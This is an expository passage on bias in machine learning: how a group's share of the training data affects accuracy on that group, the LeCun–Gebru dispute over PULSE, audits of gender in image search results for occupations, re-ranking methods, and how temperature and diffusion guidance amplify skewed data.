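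The researchers first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. They then trained it further, a step called fine-tuning, on sets of fixed size in which one group's allocation ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated these eleven allocations for many pairs of groups, with nine runs each, and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. A slope of 0.05 means accuracy on a group rises by about five percentage points as its allocation goes from 0% to 100%.

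The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data had included no images from that source. But the X-ray model did about equally well on older patients whether all or none of its fine-tuning examples came from them. The table gives the average slope for several pairs of groups, first when the researchers adjusted the whole model and then when they adjusted only its last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into an answer.

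| Dataset and pair of groups | Whole model adjusted | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by source of image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments, by whether they mention sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions, by sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays, front or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays, by age (under or over 60) | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
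| Skin lesions, split at random | −0.010 | −0.001 |

The random split shows how large a slope can arise by chance in the skin images. Compared with that slope, the effects of age and sex on the X-ray model are negligible, but the effect of sex on the skin model is not. So there is no general answer to whether a training set needs a balance of men and women.

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for such differences, and none held across the datasets. The explanations were that extra examples help most when a group was scarce in the first round of training, when the model starts out doing badly on the group, or when the group has a lopsided mix of labels, such as very few toxic comments. The first explanation failed, for example, for patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays. They made up less than 20% of the original training data, yet the model's performance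 on them did not improve as their allocation rose.

These explanations held in some of the data. Initial accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with sensitivity to allocation in the comments and 0.52 in the X-rays, but only 0.06 in the skin images. The mix of labels was closely related to sensitivity in the comments and hardly at all elsewhere. Each of these figures is based on 10 to 22 groups, which is too few to refute any of the three explanations, but developers shouldn't rely on them.

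### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues' own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that the further apart two groups are in a model's representation, the more each group's accuracy depends on its allocation. The representation is the list of numbers into which the model converts each input before its last layer produces an answer. If malignant lesions from two groups get similar lists, and benign lesions do too, examples from either group teach the last layer what it needs for both. If the two groups' lists fall in different regions, a model trained on one group has learned little about the region where the other group lies.

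The researchers measured separation with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They compared only cases with the same label, so that a difference in how common a disease is would not count as separation.

The coloured digits show the idea most clearly. Colour is irrelevant to whether a number is odd, and the model represented red and green digits similarly. Leaving out one colour did no harm. The representations of small and large digits were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when its share of the training data approached zero. Both pairs of groups had the same size, starting accuracy and mix of labels, so these three common explanations could not account for the difference.

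They also proved a theorem for the case in which only the last layer changes. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. Take two models that share this representation but whose last layers come from training sets with different allocations. A group's accuracy under one model can then differ from its accuracy under the other by at most

2ε + the difference between the models' overall accuracies

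The last layer receives almost the same inputs from both groups, so each model's accuracy on a group must be within ε of its overall accuracy. Two models' accuracies on the same group can therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.001, the group's accuracy can change by at most 4.1 percentage points from one model to the other.

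The theorem covers yes-or-no tasks with a fixed representation and a fixed test population. It proves that the allocation of examples matters little when groups are close, but not that distant groups need their own examples. The researchers also estimated the distance one coordinate at a time and averaged the results, which can understate the distance between the full distributions. The skin dataset was so small that even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the bound there exceeded 50 percentage points and ruled out very little.

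The evidence for the other half of the hypothesis comes from experiments. In the X-rays, skin images and comments, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to allocation. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues adjusted the whole model or trained it from scratch. They also trained an X-ray model with an added penalty for separating the groups. Separation fell by 13% and the average accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. Because the penalty damaged the model this much, the result is weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, and the researchers call it preliminary.

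The method passed a more practical test on two X-ray models that other teams had already trained, each on more than a million images. Separation was largest between types of scan and smallest between men and women. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanning procedure raised group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital could measure separation in the same way before deciding which extra images to pay for.

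Alloula and colleagues warn against using such results as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. A model may be unaffected by the balance between white and non-white patients but still be affected by the balance among the many populations grouped as "non-white". They also did not test skin tone, so their findings are no reason to doubt that photographs of dark skin improved the dermatology programs.

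### The dispute over data and model design

The best-known public argument over the cause of error gaps began in June 2020 with PULSE, a program that Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University had built to turn blurred faces into sharp ones. It looks for a face that the image generator StyleGAN can produce and that would look like the blurred image when shrunk. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

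Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). LeCun wrote that the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "I'm sick of this framing." In another reply, reproduced in The Gradient, Gebru told LeCun that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias" and pointed to a tutorial on the subject.

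LeCun denied having reduced the problem to data and listed other causes: how people design the features, the model's architecture, the quantity it minimises and how people deploy it. But he argued that data had become the main cause. Older systems relied on measurements that engineers chose by hand, so the engineers' assumptions could affect the results, whereas modern networks learn their own features from raw images. LeCun preferred to fix the problem by equalising how often each category appears during training.

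Gebru's position went beyond architecture. In a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, Gebru said, "Fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and added that it is about society as well. Much of the anger in the exchange was also about LeCun explaining the subject at length to a specialist in it. Others made a narrower technical objection. Maxim Raginsky pointed out that researchers normally explain what a model learns by the interaction of data, architecture, training procedure and penalty, and saw no reason to explain bias differently. Charles Isbell argued that blaming the data takes responsibility away from the algorithm's designer.

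*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper about this kind of dispute, distinguishes where bias arises from who is responsible for it. A developer who trains a face generator on a collection of mostly white faces has made a design decision, even if the bias arises in the data.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that models themselves contribute to the harm. For example, common patterns dominate the average error, so a developer who stops training early may leave rare ones unlearned. Differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can affect the model, also makes it harder to learn a pattern that appears in only a few records. Hooker adds that changing the model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker also argues that fixing the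 data requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete labels for them, which they rarely do.

PULSE's developers saw possible causes in both the image generator, StyleGAN, and their own search method. In a section on bias, *PULSE* (2020) reports that 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were of white people, and that the search method favours the kinds of face StyleGAN produces most readily. The first public version also had a programming fault that made it return a face even when the search found none that matched the blurred original.

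In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) came close to testing LeCun's prediction about Senegal. They retrained PULSE and four other sharpening methods on two collections of faces. One had about 87,000 spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and the other had about 20,000, more than 80% of them white. They then gave each method 200 blurred faces from every category and used a classifier to check whether each sharpened face had the same apparent race as the original.

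Training on the balanced collection cut mismatches from 68% to 36% for a method called DDRM, but only from 65% to 59% for PULSE, the program that started the argument. Posterior Sampling, a method designed with fairness in mind, had a mismatch rate of 33% after training on mostly white faces and 31% after balanced training, though its pictures were blurrier. The balanced collection was also four times as large, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

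The researchers also tried inputs so blurred that they contained no information about race. After training on mostly white faces, the methods they could test this way returned white faces almost every time. After balanced training, PULSE returned no white faces, and nearly all of its output was classed as Southeast Asian or Latino. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) had earlier reported a better result for PULSE, which treated groups of animals about equally when cats made up half of the generator's training data, except when the input was a single pixel.

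LeCun was therefore right that the training faces had a large effect, and that different faces would have produced different errors. Rolf and colleagues likewise found that the composition of the data was the most consistent influence on accuracy, and that giving scarce groups more weight in training helped mainly when those groups had very few examples. But these experiments don't show that data is always the main cause. With the same mostly white faces, the mismatch rate ranged from 33% to 68% depending on the method, a difference about as large as the one that balancing the data made for DDRM. In Alloula's skin images, leaving out a source had six times as large an effect when the researchers adjusted the whole model as when they adjusted only its last layer.

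That evidence supports Hooker, as well as Gebru's objection to blaming harm on the dataset alone. It doesn't address Gebru's wider point about society, because none of these experiments examined who builds such systems or what they are used for. The results also show why it is hard to divide the blame between data and design. After training on mostly white faces, DDRM was the worst of the five methods on two measures of how evenly they treated the seven categories. After balanced training, it was level with the best, so a developer who compared the methods using a balanced collection could choose the method that would do the most harm when trained on an ordinary collection.

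## Checking image search results for occupations

A single picture could reveal one of PULSE's mistakes, but detecting a skewed association requires counting across many pictures. Image search results for occupations are convenient for this because official statistics on how many women and men do each job provide a baseline, and anyone with a browser can repeat the count.

An image search engine finds and ranks pictures that already exist on the web, so a skewed results page is evidence about the web and the ranking, not about what a model would learn. But people who train models also gather pictures from such pages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, suggest that gender bias in AI models that handle pictures comes partly from training on public images from platforms such as Google and Wikipedia. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026),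 an audit of two image generators, describes online pictures of this kind as a substantial part of such generators' training data.

### Choosing the job titles

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) set the pattern that later audits follow. The researchers started with the occupations in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables. They removed categories that combine several jobs, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", categories with no obvious search term, and jobs with different names for women and men, such as "seamstress" and "tailor". They reworded a few others, changing "Police and sheriff's patrol officers" to "police officer", for example, and all three had to agree on each new term. This left 96 occupations.

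After looking at the pictures, the researchers cut the list to 45 occupations. A search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. Pictures of hairdressers often included a client, so a label might describe the wrong person. A majority of labellers agreed on a label for only 64% of the "firefighter" pictures, largely because so many showed dark silhouettes in uniform. The researchers considered asking labellers whether the person shown did the job, but rejected the idea because a labeller who thinks of hairdressing as women's work would bring that stereotype into the data.

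Dropping more than half the list could have distorted the results. Kay and colleagues compared the 45 remaining jobs with all 535 in the official tables and found no significant difference in the mix of women and men or in the shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers. This check did not cover how photographers show the jobs. Jobs that involve clients or patients are especially likely to drop out. In Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), only 106 of 239 job titles returned a majority of pictures of someone doing the job, and "physical therapist" was not among them because most of its pictures showed people receiving treatment.

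Job titles are also not a fair sample of what people look up. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) collected 54,070 different image searches made by 643 US residents. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, meaning searches that didn't specify who should appear, and over 30% of those were about fashion. An audit of occupations can show how a search engine handles a question with a known answer, but not what mix of people a typical user sees in a day.

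### Collecting and labelling the pictures

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each job between 26 and 29 July 2013. Results change with time, place and search history, so an auditor should record the date, location and language and use a browser with no history. Results also vary at random, so Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, had 20 automated browsers run each search at the same moment.

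For each of Kay's pictures, three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, recorded how many people it showed and whether they were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The researchers kept the majority label and discarded pictures without one. They used only two genders because the official statistics do.

An auditor also has to decide whether to count pictures or people, because a single photograph of a board meeting might show nine men and one woman. Kay and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only pictures that showed one gender, whereas Pew counted every person.

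Pew used a classifier instead of human labellers to identify gender. It was right for 95% of the test faces but only 88% of a sample of search results. Such errors make a small group's share look larger than it is, as in the clinic's photographs. Suppose the classifier mislabelled 12% of women as men and 12% of men as women. If 2% of the people pictured as plumbers were women, the measured share would be 0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.12, or about 13.5%.

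### What the counts show

In the best-known of the 2013 results, women were 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives, a representation ratio of 0.41, according to a University of Washington press release about Kay's study. For authors, the figures were 25% and 56%. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of the people pictured and 50% of the workforce. These were extreme cases. For nearly half of the 45 jobs, including engineer, pharmacist and nurse practitioner, women's share of the people pictured was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce.

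Kay and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in a job's pictures from their share of its workforce. For a job that is half women, the curve gives an odds ratio of 0.77, or 77 women for every 100 men. That is 77 out of 177, or 43.5%, which the paper rounds to "about 45%". The 95% confidence interval runs from 38.9% to 48.2%, so the shortage of women is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

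The researchers also asked whether the pictures exaggerate gender imbalances in the workforce, so that a job with 75% men would have more than 75% men in its pictures. A curve that allowed for exaggeration fitted somewhat better than one that didn't, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). If both effects are real, they add up in jobs done mostly by men and roughly cancel in jobs done mostly by women.

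Later audits found a similar overall shortage of women. Pew analysed over 10,000 pictures for 105 jobs in the summer of 2018. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated Kay's comparison with workforce figures for 2020 and found little improvement. Guilbeault and colleagues collected their pictures in August 2020 and could match 685 occupations to official figures. They scored each occupation from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The averages were 0.15 for pictures and 0.08 for the workforce, which convert to the shares below.

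| Audit | Women in pictures | Women in workforce | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, for a job that is half women | 43.5% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Pew Research Center, all jobs together | 40% | 46% | 0.87 |
| Metaxa and colleagues, for a job that is half women | 42% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, average over jobs | 42.5% | 46% | 0.92 |

The four studies used different jobs, labelling methods and averages, so the small differences between their results mean little. It is more informative that they all found a shortage of about four to eight percentage points. That is far smaller than the gap for "CEO", so "CEO" is a poor guide to the typical job. Metaxa and colleagues also counted race and found that people of colour made up 16% of the pictures for an occupation in which they were 22% of workers, a ratio of 0.73.

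An average can also hide large errors in both directions. In Pew's results, women were underrepresented in the images, compared with their share of the workforce, for 57% of jobs and overrepresented for 42%. In the ten jobs where women were most underrepresented, the gap averaged 33 percentage points. Women tended to appear further down the results, with the first woman at position 3.7 on average and the first man at position 2.0. For "head cook", women were slightly overrepresented overall, but the first woman appeared in fifth place.

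Pew's results suggest that image searches understate the gender divisions between jobs, whereas Kay's suggest that they exaggerate them. In 38% of the jobs, at least 80% of workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the pictures and 2% of real ones. Classifier errors may explain part of this difference. As calculated above, a 12% error rate would turn 2% into more than 9%, so the error rate for plumbers must have been lower, but even a lower rate could account for much of the apparent diversity. The evidence is therefore less clear on whether search results exaggerate the divisions in the workforce than on whether they show too few women.

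### Pictures compared with text, and how they portray people

Guilbeault and colleagues studied 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words, including jobs and other categories such as "neighbour" and "friend". They collected the top 100 Google image results for each category, 349,500 in all, and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. For comparison, they used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing words, computed from more than 100 billion words of Google News. They scored each category by whether its numbers were closer to those of words such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". The embeddings covered 2,986 of the categories.

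In the pictures, 62% of categories leaned male, compared with 56% in the text. The average score was 0.14 for pictures and 0.03 for text, and pictures were also more extreme in categories that leaned female. The "amplification" in the paper's title is relative to text, public opinion and the workforce, not to any model's training data. One weakness is that the two scores measure different things. A picture score of 1 means that every face is male, while a text score of 1 goes to whichever category is most strongly associated with men. Guilbeault and colleagues report that other ways of scaling the text give the same result. Some difference is also to be expected because a sentence like "The doctor administered the test" can leave out the doctor's gender, which a photograph can hardly do.

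Search results can also differ in how they portray women and men, which a count of each does not measure. In Kay's second study, workers rated the first eight men and first eight women for each job on eight adjectives, such as "professional", "competent" and "provocative". They rated people of the job's usual gender as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. The researchers call the worst cases the "sexy construction worker problem", because many pictures of female construction workers showed models in costume. The ratings could partly reflect the raters' own prejudices, which the study could not separate from real differences between the pictures. Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) describes a later study in which working women also looked younger than men.

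### What the pictures do to viewers

For their third study, Kay and colleagues built pages of eight pictures by reordering real search results. A page might show only men, equal numbers of men and women, the job's actual gender mix, or the reverse of that mix. Each participant picked one image for an imaginary business presentation and rated the page from 1 to 5. Participants preferred pictures that matched the job's usual gender, even after the researchers allowed for how professional and attractive the people looked. In a job that is 90% men, the fitted model puts the odds of picking a man's picture at about 1.7 times those of picking a comparable woman's. The odds favor a woman's picture by about 2.2 times in a job that is 90% women, though both estimates are imprecise. The page ratings followed the same pattern, and women and men judged similarly.

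The fourth study asked whether a page changes what people believe about a job. Participants estimated the percentage of women in it, along with questions about pay-offs such as prestige to disguise the purpose. Two weeks later they saw a manipulated page for the same job and answered again. The best fit, in percentages, was

new estimate = 7.4 + 0.07 × women on the page + 0.80 × earlier estimate

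This is the source of the often-repeated figure that search results account for 7% of viewers' later opinion, which does not mean that estimates moved by seven points. Someone who first estimated 30% women would be expected to say about 32% after seeing a page with 10% women, and about 36% after a page with 60%. The first estimates were already fairly accurate, and a single viewing has a small effect. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effect might add up with repeated exposure, but they did not test this.

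Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Participants in one group each found and uploaded pictures of 22 occupations, those in a second group found written descriptions of the occupations in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation. The strength of association, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in either of the others, and the text group did not differ from the controls. For instance, on a scale where −1 means entirely female, "model" scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

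The researchers also gave an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed stronger bias than the controls, and still did three days later, but it did not differ significantly from the text group (p = 0.09). The test's reliability is disputed, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat these results as suggestive.

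People's estimates shift much more when a page is extreme and they answer at once. Rohrbach and colleagues showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock page of image results for their lower house of parliament, with either equal numbers of women and men or about one woman to nine men. After seeing the lopsided page, people underestimated the share of women by 10.9 percentage points on average, compared with an average error of 0.09 points after the balanced page. The pages differed by about 40 points, so estimates shifted by roughly a quarter of that difference, compared with 7% in Kay's study. The effect may be larger because Rohrbach's participants had to look at the page for 20 seconds and because most people know less about parliaments than about common jobs.

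Image search results can also affect choices. In experiments by Vlasceanu and Amodio, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, people saw invented search pages for little-known professions, and those who saw a more balanced page chose to hire more women. Gleason and colleagues report that in Metaxa's research, the mix of people on a page also changed how interested participants were in a job and whether they expected to feel valued in it. Participants were answering researchers' questions, so the findings show that pictures can influence such judgements, but not how often they change real careers or hiring decisions.

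### A repair that covered one search term

Kay's study attracted wide attention, and Google changed the results for "CEO" and some other jobs. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested how thorough the change was. A search for "CEO" returned a gender mix close to the workforce's, though not half women. But the first pictures for "CEO United States" were almost all of men, and those for "CEO UK" were all of men. Bing's results followed the same pattern.

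The full test covered ten of Kay's occupations, including nurse, engineer and truck driver. Feng and Shah searched for each with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia), and collected up to 200 pictures per search. They compared five automatic gender classifiers with human labels and found only Amazon's acceptable. It failed on searches where it found faces in fewer than half of the pictures, so human workers labelled the pictures from those searches.

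Adding the country to the search changed the share of women on all four engines, most clearly among the first 50 pictures. Even the synonyms "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned different mixes of men and women. This may explain why Pew, searching for "chief executive" in 2018, still found that only 10% of the people pictured were women, compared with 28% of chief executives in the workforce. An auditor should try several wordings of each job title, because a wording that has already drawn complaints may be the least typical.

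Feng and Shah propose re-ranking, which means changing the order of the pictures an engine has already found. They tested three methods:

- Random swapping gives each picture a fixed chance of trading places with a random one further down.
- Relevance-aware swapping does the same but moves the top pictures less often, on the assumption that the engine put the most relevant ones first.
- The "fairness-greedy" method uses the workforce's mix as a target. At each position it checks which gender is furthest below its target so far and moves up the next picture of that gender.

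If the target is 27% women and the first picture shows a man, the third method puts pictures of women in positions 2, 5 and 9, as long as the engine has found at least three.

Feng and Shah scored each page by computing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the workforce and the first picture, the first two, the first three and so on, then averaging the results. Lower scores mean a closer match to the workforce. The table gives Google's scores for five of the searches that included "United States", with the strongest setting they tested for each kind of swapping.

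| Job | Original order | Random swapping | Relevance-aware swapping | Fairness-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.189 | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| CEO | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.021 |
| Biologist | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.007 |

Only the third method helped every time. The University of Washington's account of the study describes all three as successful for "CEO United States", but random swapping lowered that score by only 0.028, less than the 0.087 by which its results typically varied between runs. Swapping made the truck-driver page worse because the page's original order was already close to the target.

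Re-ranking can change who appears first but not the gender mix among all 200 pictures, so it can't add women the engine never found. The best method also needs a gender label for every picture and an official figure for every job. The scores measure only the gender mix, not how users rate the pages, and Kay's third study suggests that some users would rate the re-ranked pages lower.

### Newer checks, on politicians

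Recent audits have looked at politics, where the actual makeup of each legislature is also on record. In August 2023, Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" to each. Women were 29.2% of the people shown for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper ones, while they held 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. But compared with their share of each chamber, women were significantly underrepresented in the pictures for 20 chambers, including the US Senate, and overrepresented for 21. In a second round in March 2024, with 152,098 pictures from 11 countries, chambers with more women again had more women in their results, though each extra percentage point in a chamber's share of women went with only half a point more in the pictures.

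*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) reports that women were about 39% of the people in image results for candidates before the 2023 Swiss elections. Neither study shows that the problem with occupations has gone away. A parliament has a fixed list of members, most with official portraits, so it is probably easier for a search engine to show them accurately than to show software developers accurately.

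### Why the results are skewed

Kay and colleagues did not try to establish the cause. Later evidence points to at least three causes: which pictures exist, how the search engine ranks them, and what viewers prefer.

Personal blogs were the most common source of the pictures in Guilbeault's study, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites, so a page of search results reflects thousands of separate decisions about whom to show. In an interview for *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes* (Reese, 2024), Guilbeault says that there are more pictures of men online, but ample pictures of both women and men in every occupation the team studied. If so, a lack of pictures can't explain why women are scarce in the top 100 results. A lack of suitable pictures might explain it in some jobs, if many of the available pictures of women show models posing in hard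 hats.

Ranking determines which of the available pictures people see. Searches for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" give different results even though both terms describe the same workforce, so the difference must come from the words that accompany the pictures online and from how the engine uses them. In the re-ranking experiments, reordering the existing pictures was enough to bring the top results close to the makeup of the workforce.

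Viewers' preferences may then feed back into the ranking. According to Guilbeault, search engines adapt to their users, so when people click on or download pictures of female nurses, similar pictures become more likely to appear in later searches. If an engine treated choices like those of Kay's participants as signs of relevance, it would rank pictures of each job's majority gender higher. Outsiders have to infer this, because the companies keep their ranking systems secret.

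This loop would explain exaggeration better than the general shortage of women. Kay's participants preferred whichever gender was usual for the job and showed no overall preference for men. For a job that is half women, their choices would not reduce women's share of the search results to 43.5%. The larger number of pictures of men online is a more likely cause of that shortage.

### What mix should the results show?

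Kay and colleagues set out three options for image search results without choosing between them: keep or exaggerate the current skew, match the workforce, or show equal numbers of women and men. In 2013, for example, about 13% of the people in the image results for "engineer" were women, which was close to the real share but only about a quarter of the share needed for equal numbers.

One argument for leaving the results alone is that people use a search engine to find pictures they consider good, and they rate stereotypical pages of results higher. If the results follow the images available, the company also does not have to sort strangers by apparent gender or decide what society should look like. But this argument is weaker for a page like the one for "CEO" in 2013, which misinformed people about a matter of fact. It also depends on the present order being neutral, and earlier clicks may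 have partly produced that order.

The argument for making search results match the workforce is accuracy. Doing so would correct the largest errors, change most pages only slightly and, according to Kay and colleagues, have little effect on how people rate them. But it is hard to decide which workforce to match. Pew searched in 18 countries but could not get comparable labour figures for all of them, and a user in India searching for "professor" may want neither the American mix nor the Indian one. Many searches for people, such as those about fashion, have no official figure to match. Accurate results would also continue to show the effects of past exclusion from a job. Rohrbach and colleagues ask whether a search engine that accurately reflects an unequal legislature becomes another obstacle to changing it.

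Showing equal numbers of women and men would avoid suggesting to anyone that a job is for other people. Emory News' *Gender representation key to women's job interest, study suggests* (2026) reports that women prefer fields with more women in them, which may help explain why some fields stay mostly male. That research was about the fields themselves, not pictures of them, but together with Metaxa's experiment it makes it plausible that search images affect career interest. However, the page would misstate the facts, most of all for lopsided jobs. Only 2% of US plumbers are women. Showing 50% instead of 2% would raise a viewer's guess of that share by about 3.4 percentage points on Kay's estimate, or by about 13 on the stronger effect in Rohrbach's experiment. Kay and colleagues expect that users would rate such pages lower at first, though perhaps not once their expectations had changed.

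The best standard depends on what the user is doing. Matching the workforce is best for someone who wants to know who does a job. Someone choosing a picture for a slide or a textbook needs a good selection, and near-equal numbers at the top of the page would provide one without implying anything about the workforce. A search engine usually can't tell these users apart. Where reliable figures exist, matching the workforce is the more defensible default, because it is the only one of the three standards that an outsider can check against facts.

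A developer who downloads search results as training data has more freedom, because the training set doesn't have to keep the page's mix of images. The developer could select equal numbers of women and men from 200 results for "construction worker", whatever order they appeared in. That would balance the numbers, but if the men are working on a building site and the women are posing in costume, a model trained on the images would still learn two different meanings of the same job title.

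## How models copy skewed associations, and when they exaggerate them

Suppose that 70% of the training pictures captioned with a certain job show men, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. Its output can still differ from the data, depending on how it turns probabilities into pictures. If it samples faithfully, producing each kind of picture as often as it occurred in training, 70% of its pictures will show men. If it always gives the likeliest answer, 100% will. A model that squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1 falls in between:

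0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

The faithful model copies the skew in its training data, and the other two amplify it. More generally, a model can raise each probability to some power before rescaling. Powers above 1 amplify the skew, and powers below 1 reduce it. A power of 0.5 turns 70% into about 60%. An even split stays even at any power, so this method can't create a skew where there was none.

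### Sharpening in real models

Language models have a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the probabilities of possible next words. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, and a temperature of 0 makes the model pick the most likely word every time.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. At each step, a technique called guidance compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the prompt better. If the strength of the guidance is w, the weight on pictures of men is roughly

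(men's share for this job)^(1 + w) / (men's share of all pictures)^w

and the weight on pictures of women follows the same formula. With w = 1 and equal numbers of men and women in the data as a whole, guidance turns 70% into 84%, as squaring does. If men make up 60% of all the pictures, it turns 70% into 78%, because a male majority is then less distinctive of the job.

Programs that label pictures usually give only the likeliest answer, so they are also prone to amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early example. It studied models that predict several connected facts about a picture, such as the activity and who is doing it. In one training set, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and models trained on such data widened the gaps. If a picture of a cook leaves the person's gender unclear, "woman" is more likely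 to be right, and a model that always guesses it enlarges the majority. The researchers reduced the effect by constraining the model's predictions across a whole collection of pictures instead of letting it judge each one separately.

An image generator's settings can affect whether it exaggerates a skew in its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small diffusion models on data with a known skew, such as handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 90% of the time. The same trained models produced the usual pairing less often than it occurred in the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when guidance was strong.

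When the team asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open image generator, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps also raised the share of men, from 94.9% to 98.7%. A score that estimates how much people would like the pictures stopped improving early, while the share of men kept rising. The researchers expected random noise added during the process to produce more of the rare cases, but it produced fewer. They suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common type, so a random jump to another path usually lands on one of those. They did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so we can tell from the lawyer figures that settings change the skew, but not whether the model amplified it.

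### Following one distortion from the web into models

Age is a useful test case because stereotypes about it, unlike many others, can be checked against people's actual ages. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men on all five sites.

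For the Google pictures, human labellers put each face into one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54, and placed women about a third of a band lower on average. The labellers' stereotypes could have produced that result, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose ages are on record. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The film industry's casting habits may explain much of this gap, but they don't explain why the same pattern appears in pictures of ordinary jobs. The pattern also appears in collections that developers use to train models. In one set of about 24,000 faces from across the web, an automatic classifier estimated that the women were 5.1 years younger.

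The census does not break down individual occupations by age and gender, so the researchers compared whole industries. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older. Men also tended to look older than women in better-paid and more prestigious jobs, though these correlations were weak (around 0.1).

The researchers then looked for the same association in nine language models trained on text from the internet. They used the models' internal numbers to score the social categories from their earlier study of image search, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", from female to male and from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, categories that scored as more male also tended to score as older, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models had the same pattern. The correlation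 measures how consistently maleness and age go together in a model, not the age gap between women and men in years.

An experiment with 459 Americans, set up much like the team's earlier one on gender, tested whether the pictures affect beliefs about age. Participants uploaded a picture for each occupation, then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group made the same estimates without searching for occupations. Participants guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group after uploading a picture of a woman, and 0.64 years higher after uploading a picture of a man. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of a job as young and female might have picked a picture of a young woman. The control group also gave lower ages for jobs they associated with women, but that gap was 0.84 years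 wider among people who had searched for occupations, which is better evidence that the pictures had an effect.

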